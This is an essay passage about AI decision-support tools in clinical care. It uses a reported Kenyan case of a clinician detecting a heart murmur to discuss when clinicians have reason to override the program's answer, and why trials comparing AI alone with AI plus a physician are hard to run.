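A clinician examining a patient may find something the program cannot detect. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a Kenyan clinical officer named Njeri who examined an infant after a program called AI Consult had checked her work. Through her stethoscope she heard a whoosh, a sign of a possible heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. She said she would have missed it on any other day. The program could not listen to the infant's heart, and Njeri might not have listened carefully without the program.

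This suggests that a clinician should change the program's answer mainly when he has information it lacked, such as a murmur he heard, an old test result or a sign that the patient is playing down a symptom. He has much less reason to change it if he has read the same summary and merely disagrees, unless he is a better judge of such cases than the program. Where possible, he could enter the new information and run the program again, so that its answer takes the information into account. But finding and entering such information takes time. A physician with a minute per case is unlikely to find any, and will mostly either approve the program's answer or replace it with a hurried guess.

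No trial described here settles the question by comparing AI alone with AI plus a clinician on real patients. Liability rules, regulation and payment systems make such a trial difficult, because the AI would have to treat some patients without a physician. Utah's acne pilot comes close to such a trial once physicians check only a sample of the prescriptions. However, the company has to report how often its program agrees with physicians, which doesn't show whether the program or the physician was right when they disagree.
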